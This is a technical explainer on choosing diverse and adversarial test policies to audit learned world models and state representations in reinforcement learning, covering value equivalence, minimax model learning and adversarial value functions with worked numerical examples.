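# Choosing diverse and adversarial test policies for auditing learned world models and representations

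## What a test policy is and why the choice changes the verdict

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a history of observations and a choice of actions. Engineers use world models to plan, to train robots and game-playing agents without real trials, and to estimate how well a controller will perform before anyone runs it. Auditing a world model means comparing its predictions with what really happens. To bring about the situations where the two are compared, an auditor needs policies, which are rules for choosing actions, such as how to steer a car or push a block. The policies used in an audit form the test policy set. If none of them leads to a certain kind of situation, the audit can't reveal the model's errors there, so the same model can pass with one test policy set and fail with another.

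### States, policies, values and codes

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of every object on a table. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent often sees only part of the state, such as a camera image. Its history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy, written $\pi$, maps what the agent has observed to an action or to a distribution over actions.

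The value function of a policy gives, for each starting state, the sum of future rewards that the policy can expect. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard discounted form, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face amount, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big].$$

Averaging over the starting states gives a single number for the whole policy, $J(\pi)$, its value.

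Occupancy records where a policy spends its time. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, write it as the discounted count of visits to each pair of state and action:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big],\qquad J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

So a policy's value is its occupancy multiplied by the rewards, and a pair that the policy never visits has no weight in it.

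A model's error also depends on the policy used to test it. The simulation lemma, due to Kearns and Singh, bounds the difference between a policy's predicted and real value. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version for rewards between 0 and 1, in which the difference is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the model's one-step error, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. With $\gamma=0.9$ the factor is 180, so an average one-step error of 0.01 still allows a value error of 1.8 when the maximum value is 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version with two terms, one for the model's bias and one for the distance between the policy under test and the policy that collected the data. A model with small errors on its training data can therefore have a loose guarantee for a policy that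 acts very differently from the one that collected the data.

A representation is a learned mapping from observations or histories to a code, a compact list of numbers from which the system makes predictions or decisions. A good code leaves out irrelevant details. In an example from Dann and colleagues, a television plays static in the background. A model that drops the static does badly if the auditor compares whole predicted trajectories, yet it gets the value of every policy right. A code can also leave out something that matters, and prediction error is a poor guide to whether it has. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that a model may produce plausible video while its code fails to distinguish situations that call for different actions.

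*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a new route to follow in a simulated two-room maze, through positions already familiar from training. Prediction error fell, but the models that learned from images planned worse. Predictors that received the agent's true position planned as well as before, which suggests that the learned representations caused the decline.

### Recorded futures and chosen actions

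In an open-loop test, the auditor feeds the model a real history and compares the predicted continuation with the real one. In a closed-loop test, the policy acts on the model's own predictions. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether world models reproduce the failures of robot policies, the policy chooses an action from its past observations, the robot's state and the task instruction. The model then predicts the next observation and returns it to the policy, which chooses again. The same policy also runs in a simulator or on a physical robot from matching initial conditions, and the auditor compares the two runs. A closed-loop test uses very little of the real recording. *ProWorld* (2026), which presents a multi-view model for evaluating robot policies, supplies only the initial frames, and in one of its evaluations most tasks then need more than 80 rounds of exchange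 between policy and model.

The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) explains that small errors accumulate over that many rounds because each wrong prediction becomes the input to the next choice. *World-in-World* (2025) reports large gaps between the visual quality of generated video and task success in closed-loop use. These two measurements differ in metric as well as in whether the loop is closed, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap comes from accumulated errors. Even so, benchmarks built specifically for world models mostly score open-loop prediction, according to the survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026).

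A separate distinction concerns the actions. A model can predict what usually happens next, given the habits of the policy that generated the data (the behaviour policy). Or it can predict what would happen if someone set the action from outside, whatever the behaviour policy would have done. Yu and colleagues write the two targets as

$$P(o_{t+1:t+H}\mid h_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(o_{t+1:t+H}\mid h_t,\,do(a_{t:t+H-1})),$$

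where $h_t$ is the history, $o$ the coming observations over $H$ steps, and $do$ marks actions that someone sets. Planning needs the second, since a planner's whole job is to compare actions that the behaviour policy may never have taken.

How far apart can the two be? Nam and colleagues construct an extreme case. Let the behaviour policy $\pi_E$ always take the same action in a given state $z$, and let $T^\star$ be the true rule for what comes next. The predictor

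$$\hat T(z,a)=T^\star(z,\pi_E(z))$$

discards the action $a$ and returns whatever the behaviour policy would have brought about. It has zero error on all the training data. Closing the loop makes no difference as long as the behaviour policy does the acting, because the model then gets every step right. Only a different action in a familiar state exposes it.

Trained models show milder forms of this. In recordings of Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine set actions, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. The prediction changed less in regions where the recorded actions varied little. A weak response does not prove that the prediction is wrong, as they note, but the pattern fits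 the degenerate case.

They also trained models on the original tasks and tested them on new goals that recombined familiar states and actions. When the new goal required contact with objects, prediction errors often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand, even for predictors that received the true state. When it required only free movement, the same predictors planned about as well as before, or better, so changing the policy evidently does not guarantee finding an error.

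Recorded data can answer the second kind of question under two conditions, according to Yu and colleagues. The recorded history must contain everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result, and the data must include the actions in question. A fully instrumented simulator can meet both conditions. Video of people at work generally doesn't, because nobody recorded the actions and another learned model has to infer them. When the data don't meet both conditions, the auditor has to return to the same situation, try the alternative action and observe the result.

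### A fork in the road

Suppose an agent at a fork gets a reward of 1 for turning right and 0 for turning left, and either turn ends the episode. The model predicts a reward of 1 for both turns. The behaviour policy turned left 5% of the time, so its real value is 0.95 and the model's value error is 0.05. An auditor who checks only this policy will probably be satisfied. For a policy that always turns left, the real value is 0 but the model still predicts 1, so the error is 1, the largest possible.

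| Probability of turning left | Real value | Predicted value | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Over these four policies, the mean error is 0.45 and the maximum is 1. The model gives all four the same score, so it can't be used to choose among them.

A worse case is a model that ignores the action and always predicts 0.95, the average reward in the training data. Its value error on the behaviour policy is exactly zero, and no amount of further data from that policy will raise it. Across the four policies, its mean error is 0.4 and its maximum error is 0.95, hardly better than before.

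### Four sets of policies and a declared scope

Yu and colleagues propose that a benchmark draw its policies from four sets:

- Behaviour policies, which generated the training data. At the fork this is the policy that turns left 5% of the time.
- Anchor policies, a fixed selection that runs from weak to strong performance, so that the model has real differences to get right.
- Shifted policies, which visit states and actions in different proportions from the training data. Always turning left is an example, and it could equally serve as the weak anchor.
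- Policies optimised inside the model, which the auditor obtains by letting a planner or learning algorithm search for whatever the model scores highest.

Unlike the others, the optimised policies can't be written down in advance, because they depend on the model's errors. Even if a model does well on every fixed policy, an optimiser may still find a policy that reaches states no fixed policy visited.

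How many of these sets a model has to pass depends on what the model is for. Yu and colleagues ask developers to declare a "decision contract" before testing: the family of tasks, the class of policies, the action interface, the horizon (how many steps ahead the predictions run) and the intended use, such as policy evaluation, planning or policy optimisation. They base this on earlier theory on value equivalence, under which a model is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a stated set of policies and value functions. In the fork example, a developer might declare that the model is for one-step value estimates, accurate to 0.05, for policies that turn left at most 5% of the time. The model that always predicts 1 meets that contract but fails any contract that covers choosing between left and right.

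Existing benchmarks that measure both visual quality and usefulness for control find that the two rank models differently. Yu and colleagues cite this empirical evidence to answer the objection that their claim is close to a truism, since a model for making decisions obviously needs a test on decisions. A more practical worry is that a developer can declare a scope so narrow that the model is bound to pass. The contract doesn't prevent this, but it does put the scope on record. For a model meant for policy optimisation, a narrow class of test policies is wrong because the class has to include whatever the optimiser might produce.

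### Measures of error over a set

Write $J(\pi)$ for the real value of a policy, $\hat J(\pi)$ for the value that the model predicts, and $\Pi$ for the test policy set. The mean value error, as Yu and colleagues define it, and the worst-case value error, which Dann and colleagues recommend reporting on policies held out from training, are

$$E_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|,\qquad E_{\max}=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|.$$

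Changing the set of policies affects the mean and the maximum differently. In the fork example, removing the always-left policy lowers the mean from 0.45 to about 0.27. Adding a dozen policies that resemble the behaviour policy also lowers the mean, even though the model is unchanged. Adding a policy cannot lower the maximum. But the maximum covers only the policies in the set, so for any wider class it is a lower bound on the true worst case.

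Often an auditor cares less about exact values than about which policy is better. Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of ordered pairs, among $n$ policies, that the model puts in the right order:

$$\text{PRA}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf{1}\Big[\big(\hat J(\pi_i)-\hat J(\pi_j)\big)\big(J(\pi_i)-J(\pi_j)\big)>0\Big].$$

A tie counts as a miss, so the fork model scores 0, below the 0.5 that random ordering would average. A model that overstates every value by the same amount ranks policies perfectly despite its value error. Even a small value error can produce a wrong ranking, because a worst-case error of $\epsilon$ guarantees the right order only for policies whose real values differ by more than $2\epsilon$. Yu and colleagues warn that the ranking score is unstable when the set of policies is small or the policies perform about equally well.

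The exploitability gap applies to a policy $\hat\pi$ that an optimiser has produced inside the model:

$$\text{XGap}=\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi).$$

A large positive gap means that the optimiser found behaviour that succeeds in the model but fails in reality. At the fork, the gap depends on luck, because the model rates all policies equally and the optimiser may return any of them. The gap is 0 if the chosen policy turns right and 1 if it turns left. A small gap is therefore evidence about only one optimiser on one task. *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planning method that searches inside a learned model, reports small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, over three training seeds with ten test episodes each. It gives short prediction horizons and replanning at every step as the likely reasons, but other settings may not share these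 conditions.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a stricter definition of "exploitable". Under it, a model is exploitable only if it ranks one policy strictly above another and their true ranking is strictly the opposite. The fork model gives every policy the same value, so it is unexploitable by this definition, even though its worst-case value error is 1. An auditor who reports a single measure should expect to miss failures of this kind.

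### Widening the set

An auditor can widen a set of test policies in three ways. The first is to add policies until every reachable state has a policy that reaches it reliably. The second is to train policies to behave differently from one another, in the hope that different behaviour uncovers different errors. The third is to search directly for the policy on which the model's predictions are worst.

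## Proofs about which policies are enough to check a model

If a model has finitely many states and actions, the smallest number of test policies sufficient to check it can equal the number of actions. For example, a robot with four possible moves would need four test policies, whether its world has ten states or ten million. This result requires a demanding comparison between model and reality, and the number of policies grows very quickly under easier comparisons.

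### The Bellman update

The comparison uses a one-step calculation called the Bellman update. Take any function $v$ that gives each state a number, as a guess at how much future reward the state is worth. For a policy $\pi$, the update replaces the guess at state $s$ with the reward that the policy expects on its next step, plus the discounted guess for wherever it arrives:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi(\cdot|s),\;S'\sim p(\cdot|s,A)}\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big].$$

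Here $p$ gives the probability of each next state $S'$ after action $A$. Many planning algorithms rely on this update because repeating it from any starting guess leads to the policy's value function.

A learned model has its own $p$ and $r$, so it produces its own updates, written $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

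$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v\qquad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

The two sides have to agree at every state. Each extra policy or function adds equations for the model to satisfy, so the set of models that pass can shrink but never grow. The true model always passes, and it is the only one that does if $\Pi$ contains every policy and $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function.

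### A model that swaps two actions

Suppose that in state $s$, action 1 leads to a target state with probability 0.8 and action 2 does so with probability 0.2. Otherwise the agent lands in a fallback state. The model swaps these two probabilities but is otherwise correct. Let $v$ be 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, with no reward on this step and $\gamma=0.9$.

| Policy in state $s$ | True update | Model's update | Difference |
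|---|---|---|---|
| Each action half the time | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Action 1 60% of the time | 0.504 | 0.396 | 0.108 |
| Always action 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Always action 2 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Under the uniformly random policy the two errors cancel, because the average probability of reaching the target is 0.5 in both the model and the environment. Changing $v$ therefore makes no difference. Longer runs don't help either, as long as the policy keeps choosing at random in $s$. But a planner that uses this model to reach the target will pick action 2, which succeeds 80% of the time in the model and 20% of the time in the environment.

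The 60% policy exposes the swap but misses some other errors. For example, a model that predicts 0.6 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 2 gives the correct average under this policy, 0.56. With two actions, any single policy leaves some combination of errors undetected, but testing both constant-action policies detects them all.

An auditor who checks each transition together with its action would also find the swap, even in data from the random policy. In 100 visits to $s$, the random policy takes action 1 about 50 times and reaches the target in about 40 of those, but the model predicts only 10. So random behaviour can still be used to collect the data. The auditor misses the error only when averaging over the actions, which is unavoidable if nobody recorded them. In their experiments, Grimm and colleagues gathered data with a uniformly random policy and then used the constant-action policies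 as $\Pi$.

### Why as many policies as actions can suffice

The general result concerns the pointwise span of a set of policies. A policy $\pi$ belongs to the pointwise span of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$ if, in every state, its action probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs:

$$\pi(\cdot|s)=\sum_{i}\alpha_{si}\,\pi_i(\cdot|s).$$

The weights $\alpha_{si}$ may vary by state, and some may be negative. Grimm and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that a model that passes the check for a finite set of policies and functions also passes it for every policy in the pointwise span of those policies and every linear combination of those functions.

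The proof uses the fact that the update in state $s$ is an average over actions, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. If those probabilities are a weighted sum of other policies' probabilities, the update is the same weighted sum of the other policies' updates. A model that gets each of those updates right therefore gets the policy's update right. The argument for functions is similar, because the expected value of $v$ at the next state is linear in $v$. But it requires correct rewards, since an error in the reward could otherwise offset an error in the transitions. An auditor can check the rewards separately.

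Any policy is a weighted sum of "always action 1", "always action 2" and so on, with its action probabilities as the weights. So a set of $|\mathcal{A}|$ policies is enough, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, if for every state and every action some policy in the set always takes that action in that state. Each policy can take different actions in different states. With two actions, for example, one policy could take action 1 in half of the states and action 2 in the rest, while the other does the reverse.

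Test policies that choose actions with certainty are sufficient but not necessary. In the swapped example, a policy that takes action 1 half the time and another that takes it 51% of the time also span every policy. However, the second policy's true chance of reaching the target is 0.506, against a predicted 0.494. An auditor who recorded only the outcomes would need about 7,000 visits before two standard errors shrank to that difference of 0.012. With constant actions the difference is 0.6, and a few dozen visits are enough to detect it.

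How much does each addition to the test contribute? Suppose the rewards are known, and let $\Pi$ contain $m$ policies whose action probabilities are linearly independent in every state. Let $\mathcal{V}$ contain $k$ linearly independent functions. Proposition 2 bounds the dimension of the set of transition models that still pass, meaning the number of independent ways in which a passing model can be wrong:

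$$\dim\le|\mathcal{S}|\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|-mk\big).$$

The numbers of policies and functions multiply in the bound because the test pairs each policy with each function. With 100 states and 4 actions, each new function lowers the bound by 100 if there is one policy and by 400 if there are four. Pairing all four policies with all 100 functions brings the bound to zero, so only the true model passes. One policy with all 100 functions leaves a bound of 30,000, which no further function can reduce. The bound is slightly loose because it ignores that probabilities sum to 1. A constant function counts towards $k$ but reveals nothing about transitions, because any model whose probabilities sum to 1 predicts its average correctly.

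### Every state and enough functions

The proof compares updates at every state, but a real run checks only the states that the policy visits. In a corridor entered from the left end, a policy that always steps left tests that action only in the first cell. When Grimm and colleagues turn their definition into a training loss, they also sum only over sampled states. So an auditor who follows the theorem has $|\mathcal{A}|$ ways of acting to test in each state, but still has to reach all those states, which is a hard problem in itself.

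To single out the true model, the test also needs $\mathcal{V}$ to contain as many independent functions as there are states. In practice an auditor usually has value functions for a few rewards, and *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) works out how many rewards are needed. It uses action values $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. These give a separate number for every action in every state, so they replace the constant-action policies.

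In a finite environment with random transitions, exact action values for almost any set of rewards determine the transition model if there are as many rewards as states. If transitions are deterministic, a single reward is almost always enough. If each action can lead to at most $N$ states, $N-1$ generic rewards suffice when the auditor knows which states those are, and $2N-1$ suffice when the auditor doesn't. For a robot on a grid where each move can end in any of five cells, that means four and nine rewards, respectively.

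More policies can't always make up for missing rewards. For any number of states above three, Letcher and colleagues construct environments in which no single reward identifies the transitions, even given the values of all policies at all discount factors. Their experiments are more encouraging. From an agent trained to move a simulated two-jointed arm to just four positions, they recovered a model with a normalised squared error of about 0.0001, although the agent's values were quite inaccurate. The arm moves deterministically, which makes this one of the easier cases, but its state space is continuous, and four goals don't cover all of it as the relevant theorem requires.

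An auditor might have even less information and see only which actions the model recommends. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, shows that the auditor then can't rule out a large family of wrong models, even after seeing the optimal actions for every possible reward on states and actions. If all transition probabilities are positive, the family has dimension $n(n-1)$ for $n$ states. With $m$ actions in every state, this is $1/m$ of the dimension of the space of all models.

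Batra's formula makes it easy to construct a case with two states, two actions and $\gamma=0.8$. The numbers are probabilities of moving to state 1.

| State and action | True probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, action 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| State 1, action 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| State 2, action 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| State 2, action 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Three of the model's four entries are wrong, but planning with it still gives the right actions for every reward of this kind. The errors do matter to someone who wants to know how often the system will end up in state 2. Comparing numerical values would reveal the errors, because the two value functions differ for some rewards.

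Rewards that also depend on the next state are much more informative. Batra proves that the optimal actions for all such rewards determine every transition probability in any state with at least two actions. If the model and the environment assign different probabilities to an action's outcomes, some reward on those outcomes averages zero under one and nonzero under the other. Comparing that action with an alternative then reveals the difference. This result gives firmer support to the transition-by-transition check, which also examines the state, action and outcome together.

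### Comparing whole runs

Often the practical test is to run a policy to the end, add up its rewards and compare the total with the model's forecast. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, study an idealised form of this test. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them the correct value function:

$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\qquad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi.$$

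With whole-run comparisons, the auditor no longer has to choose any functions, but the test is weaker. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model gets a policy's value function right exactly when it gets that policy's one-step update right on a single function, the policy's own value function. In the earlier example, the auditor would make four comparisons, one per policy, instead of checking 400 pairings of four policies with 100 functions.

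The pointwise-span result also fails here. The 2021 paper gives an environment with three states and two actions, and a model that has the correct values for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in a given state) but is wrong for some randomised policies. Those policies can go back and forth between two of the states, which no deterministic policy can do, and the model gets a transition on that route wrong. Every randomised policy lies in the pointwise span of the deterministic ones, so this model would have failed the one-step test.

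Many wrong models may pass even a test on all policies. Grimm and colleagues trained a model of Four Rooms, a small maze of connected rooms, and found that it predicted diagonal moves, which the maze doesn't allow. Its errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value. A model can also pass with any predictions about features that never affect reward, such as the television static in the example from Dann and colleagues.

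Such a model is good enough for planning with the given reward. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model has the correct values for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is optimal in the environment. But there are $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ deterministic policies, which is more than a million with 2 actions and 20 states. An auditor can't safely leave one out without knowing more about the environment, because it might be the only optimal policy, and the model might undervalue it enough that the planner chooses another. The guarantee also covers only the given reward, so someone who later adds a penalty for entering a certain cell of the maze can't assume that planning with the diagonal-move model will still work well.

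The value errors $E_{\text{mean}}$ and $E_{\max}$ are even weaker tests, because $J(\pi)$ averages over the starting states. A model that overestimates the value of one starting state and underestimates that of another can have zero error on both measures.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari video games by planning in a learned model, shows how narrow the set of policies can be. Under a smoothness assumption, Grimm and colleagues show that minimising MuZero's training loss also reduces the whole-run value error for one policy, the one currently generating the data. When they added a loss on stored earlier policies, the median score over 57 Atari games improved slightly. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's model was less reliable for evaluating policies that were not used in training. MuZero's search partly compensated, because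 the learned policy steered it towards actions for which the model was more accurate. The contact tasks of Nam and colleagues show a similar weakness in more recent models.

### The worst case over weightings

Instead of listing policies in advance, an auditor can search for the one that does the most damage. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, show how to do this with recorded data alone, as a way of training models. They start from an exact expression for the value error of a policy $\pi$:

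$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot|s,a)}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\star(\cdot|s,a)}[V(s')]\Big),$$

where $\hat P$ is the model's transition rule, $P^\star$ the true one, and $V$ the value function that the model assigns to $\pi$. At each place the policy really visits, the formula takes the difference between the average worth of the model's next state and that of the real next state, then adds up the differences.

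The auditor doesn't know the occupancy $d_\pi$, since nobody has run $\pi$. But the data contain each pair of state and action with some frequency $D(s,a)$, and weighting each record by $w=d_\pi/D$ makes the behaviour policy's data stand in for data from $\pi$. Voloshin and colleagues therefore define the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(w,V,\hat P)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\text{data}}\Big[w(s,a)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s\sim\hat P(\cdot|s,a)}[V(\tilde s)]-V(s')\Big)\Big]$$

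and choose the model whose largest loss, over a class $\mathcal{W}$ of weightings and a class $\mathcal{V}$ of value functions, is smallest. The same derivation works for auditing a finished model. Multiplied by $\gamma$, its largest loss bounds the value error for every policy whose true weighting is in $\mathcal{W}$ and whose value function in the model is in $\mathcal{V}$. The idea of a worst-case search carries over to representations, with the policy itself as the thing to search for.

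In the swapped example with random data, equal weights give a loss of zero. A weight of 2 on action 1 and 0 on action 2 gives a loss of 0.6 in absolute value, and multiplying by $\gamma=0.9$ gives the 0.54 in the table. The search therefore finds a constant-action policy without anyone having to propose or run it.

Voloshin and colleagues prove that if states and actions are finite, the classes are unrestricted and the data include every state-action pair at least once, the best model is the share of times each action in each state led to each next state. An unrestricted search then amounts to the transition-by-transition check. The method becomes distinct from counting when the model is too simple to fit everything. A larger $\mathcal{W}$ then protects against more policies, but the model may do worse on any one of them. In a small 2021 experiment on a simulated task of balancing a pole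 on a cart, the method predicted a new policy's value with nearly ten times less error than maximum likelihood, which fits the recorded transitions without regard to later use. Dann and colleagues pursued a similar aim in their 2026 work on training simulators for the policies that will use them.

One weak point of the guarantee is the choice of the classes $\mathcal{V}$ and $\mathcal{W}$. An auditor can calculate the value functions that a model produces and check that $\mathcal{V}$ contains them, but the true weightings depend on the real environment. If $\mathcal{W}$ doesn't contain those weightings, the bound needs an extra term whose size the auditor generally can't know.

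The recorded data also limits which policies an auditor can evaluate. At the fork in the road, the behaviour policy turned left 5% of the time, so evaluating the policy that always turns left means giving each recorded left turn a weight of 20. Among 100 records there would be about five such turns, and the estimate would depend entirely on them. If the behaviour policy had never turned left, no weighting could make up for the missing data, and the auditor would have to run a policy that turns left.

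## Proofs and small experiments on policies that expose a flawed representation

A representation can fail by giving the same code to two states that an agent should treat differently. Any prediction, value or action that the system computes from that code will then be the same for both states. An audit may still miss the problem, because the lost distinction does not affect the results under some policies.

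### Two states with one code

Suppose that in state A, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns nothing. In state B the rewards are reversed, and either action ends the episode. A representation gives A and B the same code, so any value computed from the code must be the same in both. The last column shows the squared error, summed over both states, of the best single value for that code.

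| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best action in each state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An auditor who checks the random policy finds no error. Checking the best policy doesn't reveal one either, because that policy has value 1 in both states. Yet an agent that sees only the code couldn't follow the best policy.

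*Transfer RL Across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) defines a representation as sufficient for a fixed policy if some function of the code gives that policy's value in every state. By this definition, the merged code is sufficient for only the first two of the four policies in the table.

A stricter requirement concerns optimal behaviour under a set of rewards $\mathcal{R}$. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, define two versions. A representation is $\pi^*$-sufficient if states with the same code have the same optimal actions under every reward in the set. It is $Q^*$-sufficient if they also have the same optimal action values:

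$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\;Q^*_r(s_1,a)=Q^*_r(s_2,a)\quad\text{for all }a\text{ and all }r\in\mathcal{R}.$$

The merged code is neither $\pi^*$-sufficient nor $Q^*$-sufficient. If action 1 instead earned 1 in A and 0.6 in B, and action 2 earned 0 in both, the code would be $\pi^*$-sufficient but not $Q^*$-sufficient. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values from experience, provably converges to an optimal policy with a $Q^*$-sufficient code, but it may fail with a code that is only $\pi^*$-sufficient.

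Going further and requiring the code to represent the values of all policies can be too strict. Suppose action 1 earns 1 in both states and action 2 earns nothing, so that A and B are interchangeable and merging them does no harm. A policy that takes action 1 in A and action 2 in B is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, so the merged code fails. Similarly, a policy that turns left whenever the television static flickers would count against a code that rightly leaves the static out.

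Sun and colleagues avoid this by considering only deterministic policies that take the same action in states with the same code, and requiring those states to have the same action values under each such policy. The harmless merge now passes, but the harmful one still fails because under "always action 1", action 1 has value 1 in A and 0 in B. They also prove that if the error over these policies is at most $\epsilon$, approximate policy iteration (repeatedly estimating a policy's values and then improving it) ends up within $2\gamma^2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the optimal action values. With $\gamma=0.9$ the factor is 162, so an error of 0.01 still allows a shortfall of 1.62.

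### Flaws that survive full coverage

A representation can merge states harmfully even when its training data come from a policy that reaches every state. Rakelly and colleagues assumed such data, along with perfect optimisation, and studied three common training objectives. The first trains the code to be informative about later codes, without using the action. The second trains the codes before and after a step to reveal which action the agent took. The third, the forward objective, trains the current code and action together to be informative about the next code. Only the forward objective guarantees a sufficient representation for every reward.

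Their counterexample for the objective without actions has four states. In two of them, the actions lead to the same two next states, but which action leads to which is swapped. A policy that picks each action half the time produces the same distribution of next states from both, so merging them doesn't worsen the objective. An agent that planned with the merged representation earned 0.5 instead of the possible 1.0. The swapped-action model in the previous section went undetected for the same reason.

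They also ran experiments on a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each representation on 50,000 transitions from a uniformly random policy, which was enough to cover the game's states, then froze it and trained an agent on top. A representation trained to recover actions can omit the fruit, because the agent doesn't control it. Agents that used this representation learned more slowly and reached a lower return, and a decoder trained to locate the fruit from it had high error.

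In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch anything. A single action set the gripper, so under random play its current position did not help predict its future one. The representation learned with the action-free objective kept almost no information about the gripper, and a decoder could guess its position only about as well as chance. The forward objective worked in both games. Random coloured circles in the background made the differences larger.

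An auditor who already suspected the gripper could test a policy that opens it just before the fruit lands, but usually the auditor doesn't know what information the code has lost.

### Adversarial value functions

Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, show how to search for revealing policies without knowing what is missing. In their setting the code gives each state $x$ a short list of features $\phi(x)$, and the system approximates a value function by a weighted sum of those features. The representation's error is the worst error over all policies, with the best weights $\theta$ for each:

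$$L(\phi)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{x}\big(\phi(x)^{\top}\theta-V^{\pi}(x)\big)^2.$$

We can picture this in the two-state example by plotting each policy as a point, with its value in A on one axis and its value in B on the other. The points for all policies, including randomised ones, fill the square with corners at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The merged code can represent only points on the diagonal where the two values are equal, and a policy's error is its squared distance from that diagonal. The corners (1,0) and (0,1) are furthest from it, and they belong to the two constant-action policies.

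The general argument has the same form. With $n$ states, the value functions of all policies form a shape with flat sides and corners in $n$ dimensions, and the values that the code can represent form a flat subspace. Let $\delta$ be the direction that runs perpendicularly from the subspace to the worst value function. The error there is the square of $\delta^{\top}V$, so the worst value function is also the one that maximises $\delta^{\top}V$. This is a linear function, and it reaches its maximum at an outer corner of the shape. Every outer corner is the value function of a deterministic policy, so no randomised policy can produce a larger error than the worst deterministic one. (The whole-run test of a world model has no such guarantee.)

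Bellemare and colleagues call the value functions at these corners adversarial value functions. Their procedure for finding some of them is short:

1. Draw a random weight $\delta(x)$ between −1 and 1 for every state.
2. Solve for the policy that maximises the weighted value $\sum_x\delta(x)V^{\pi}(x)$.
3. Compute that policy's value function, and repeat with new weights.

They use the results to train a representation, but an auditor could also measure how well a finished representation fits them. A positive weight on a state favours policies that do well from that state, and a negative weight favours policies that do badly from it. In the two-state example, two positive weights produce the best policy and two negative weights produce the worst, and neither policy reveals the flaw. Weights of opposite sign produce a constant-action policy that exposes the merge, so half of all random draws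 of the weights find the flaw.

In a larger environment the routes from different states cross, and a state with a positive weight may lie on the way from several with negative ones. The solution depends on a net flow, which adds up each state's own weight and the discounted weight arriving from elsewhere:

$$d_\pi(x)=\delta(x)+\gamma\sum_{x'}P^{\pi}(x\mid x')\,d_\pi(x').$$

The policy takes the action with the highest value where the flow is positive and the action with the lowest value where it is negative. The signs of the flow at the $n$ states determine the value function, so there are at most $2^n$ adversarial value functions, compared with $|\mathcal{A}|^n$ deterministic policies. For a maze with 104 states and 4 actions, that is about $2\times10^{31}$ compared with $4\times10^{62}$, both too many to list. Finding the best policy for a single weighting is NP-hard, so no known algorithm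 does it efficiently in every case. Bellemare and colleagues used gradient ascent, which sometimes stopped at a local optimum but generally found reasonable solutions.

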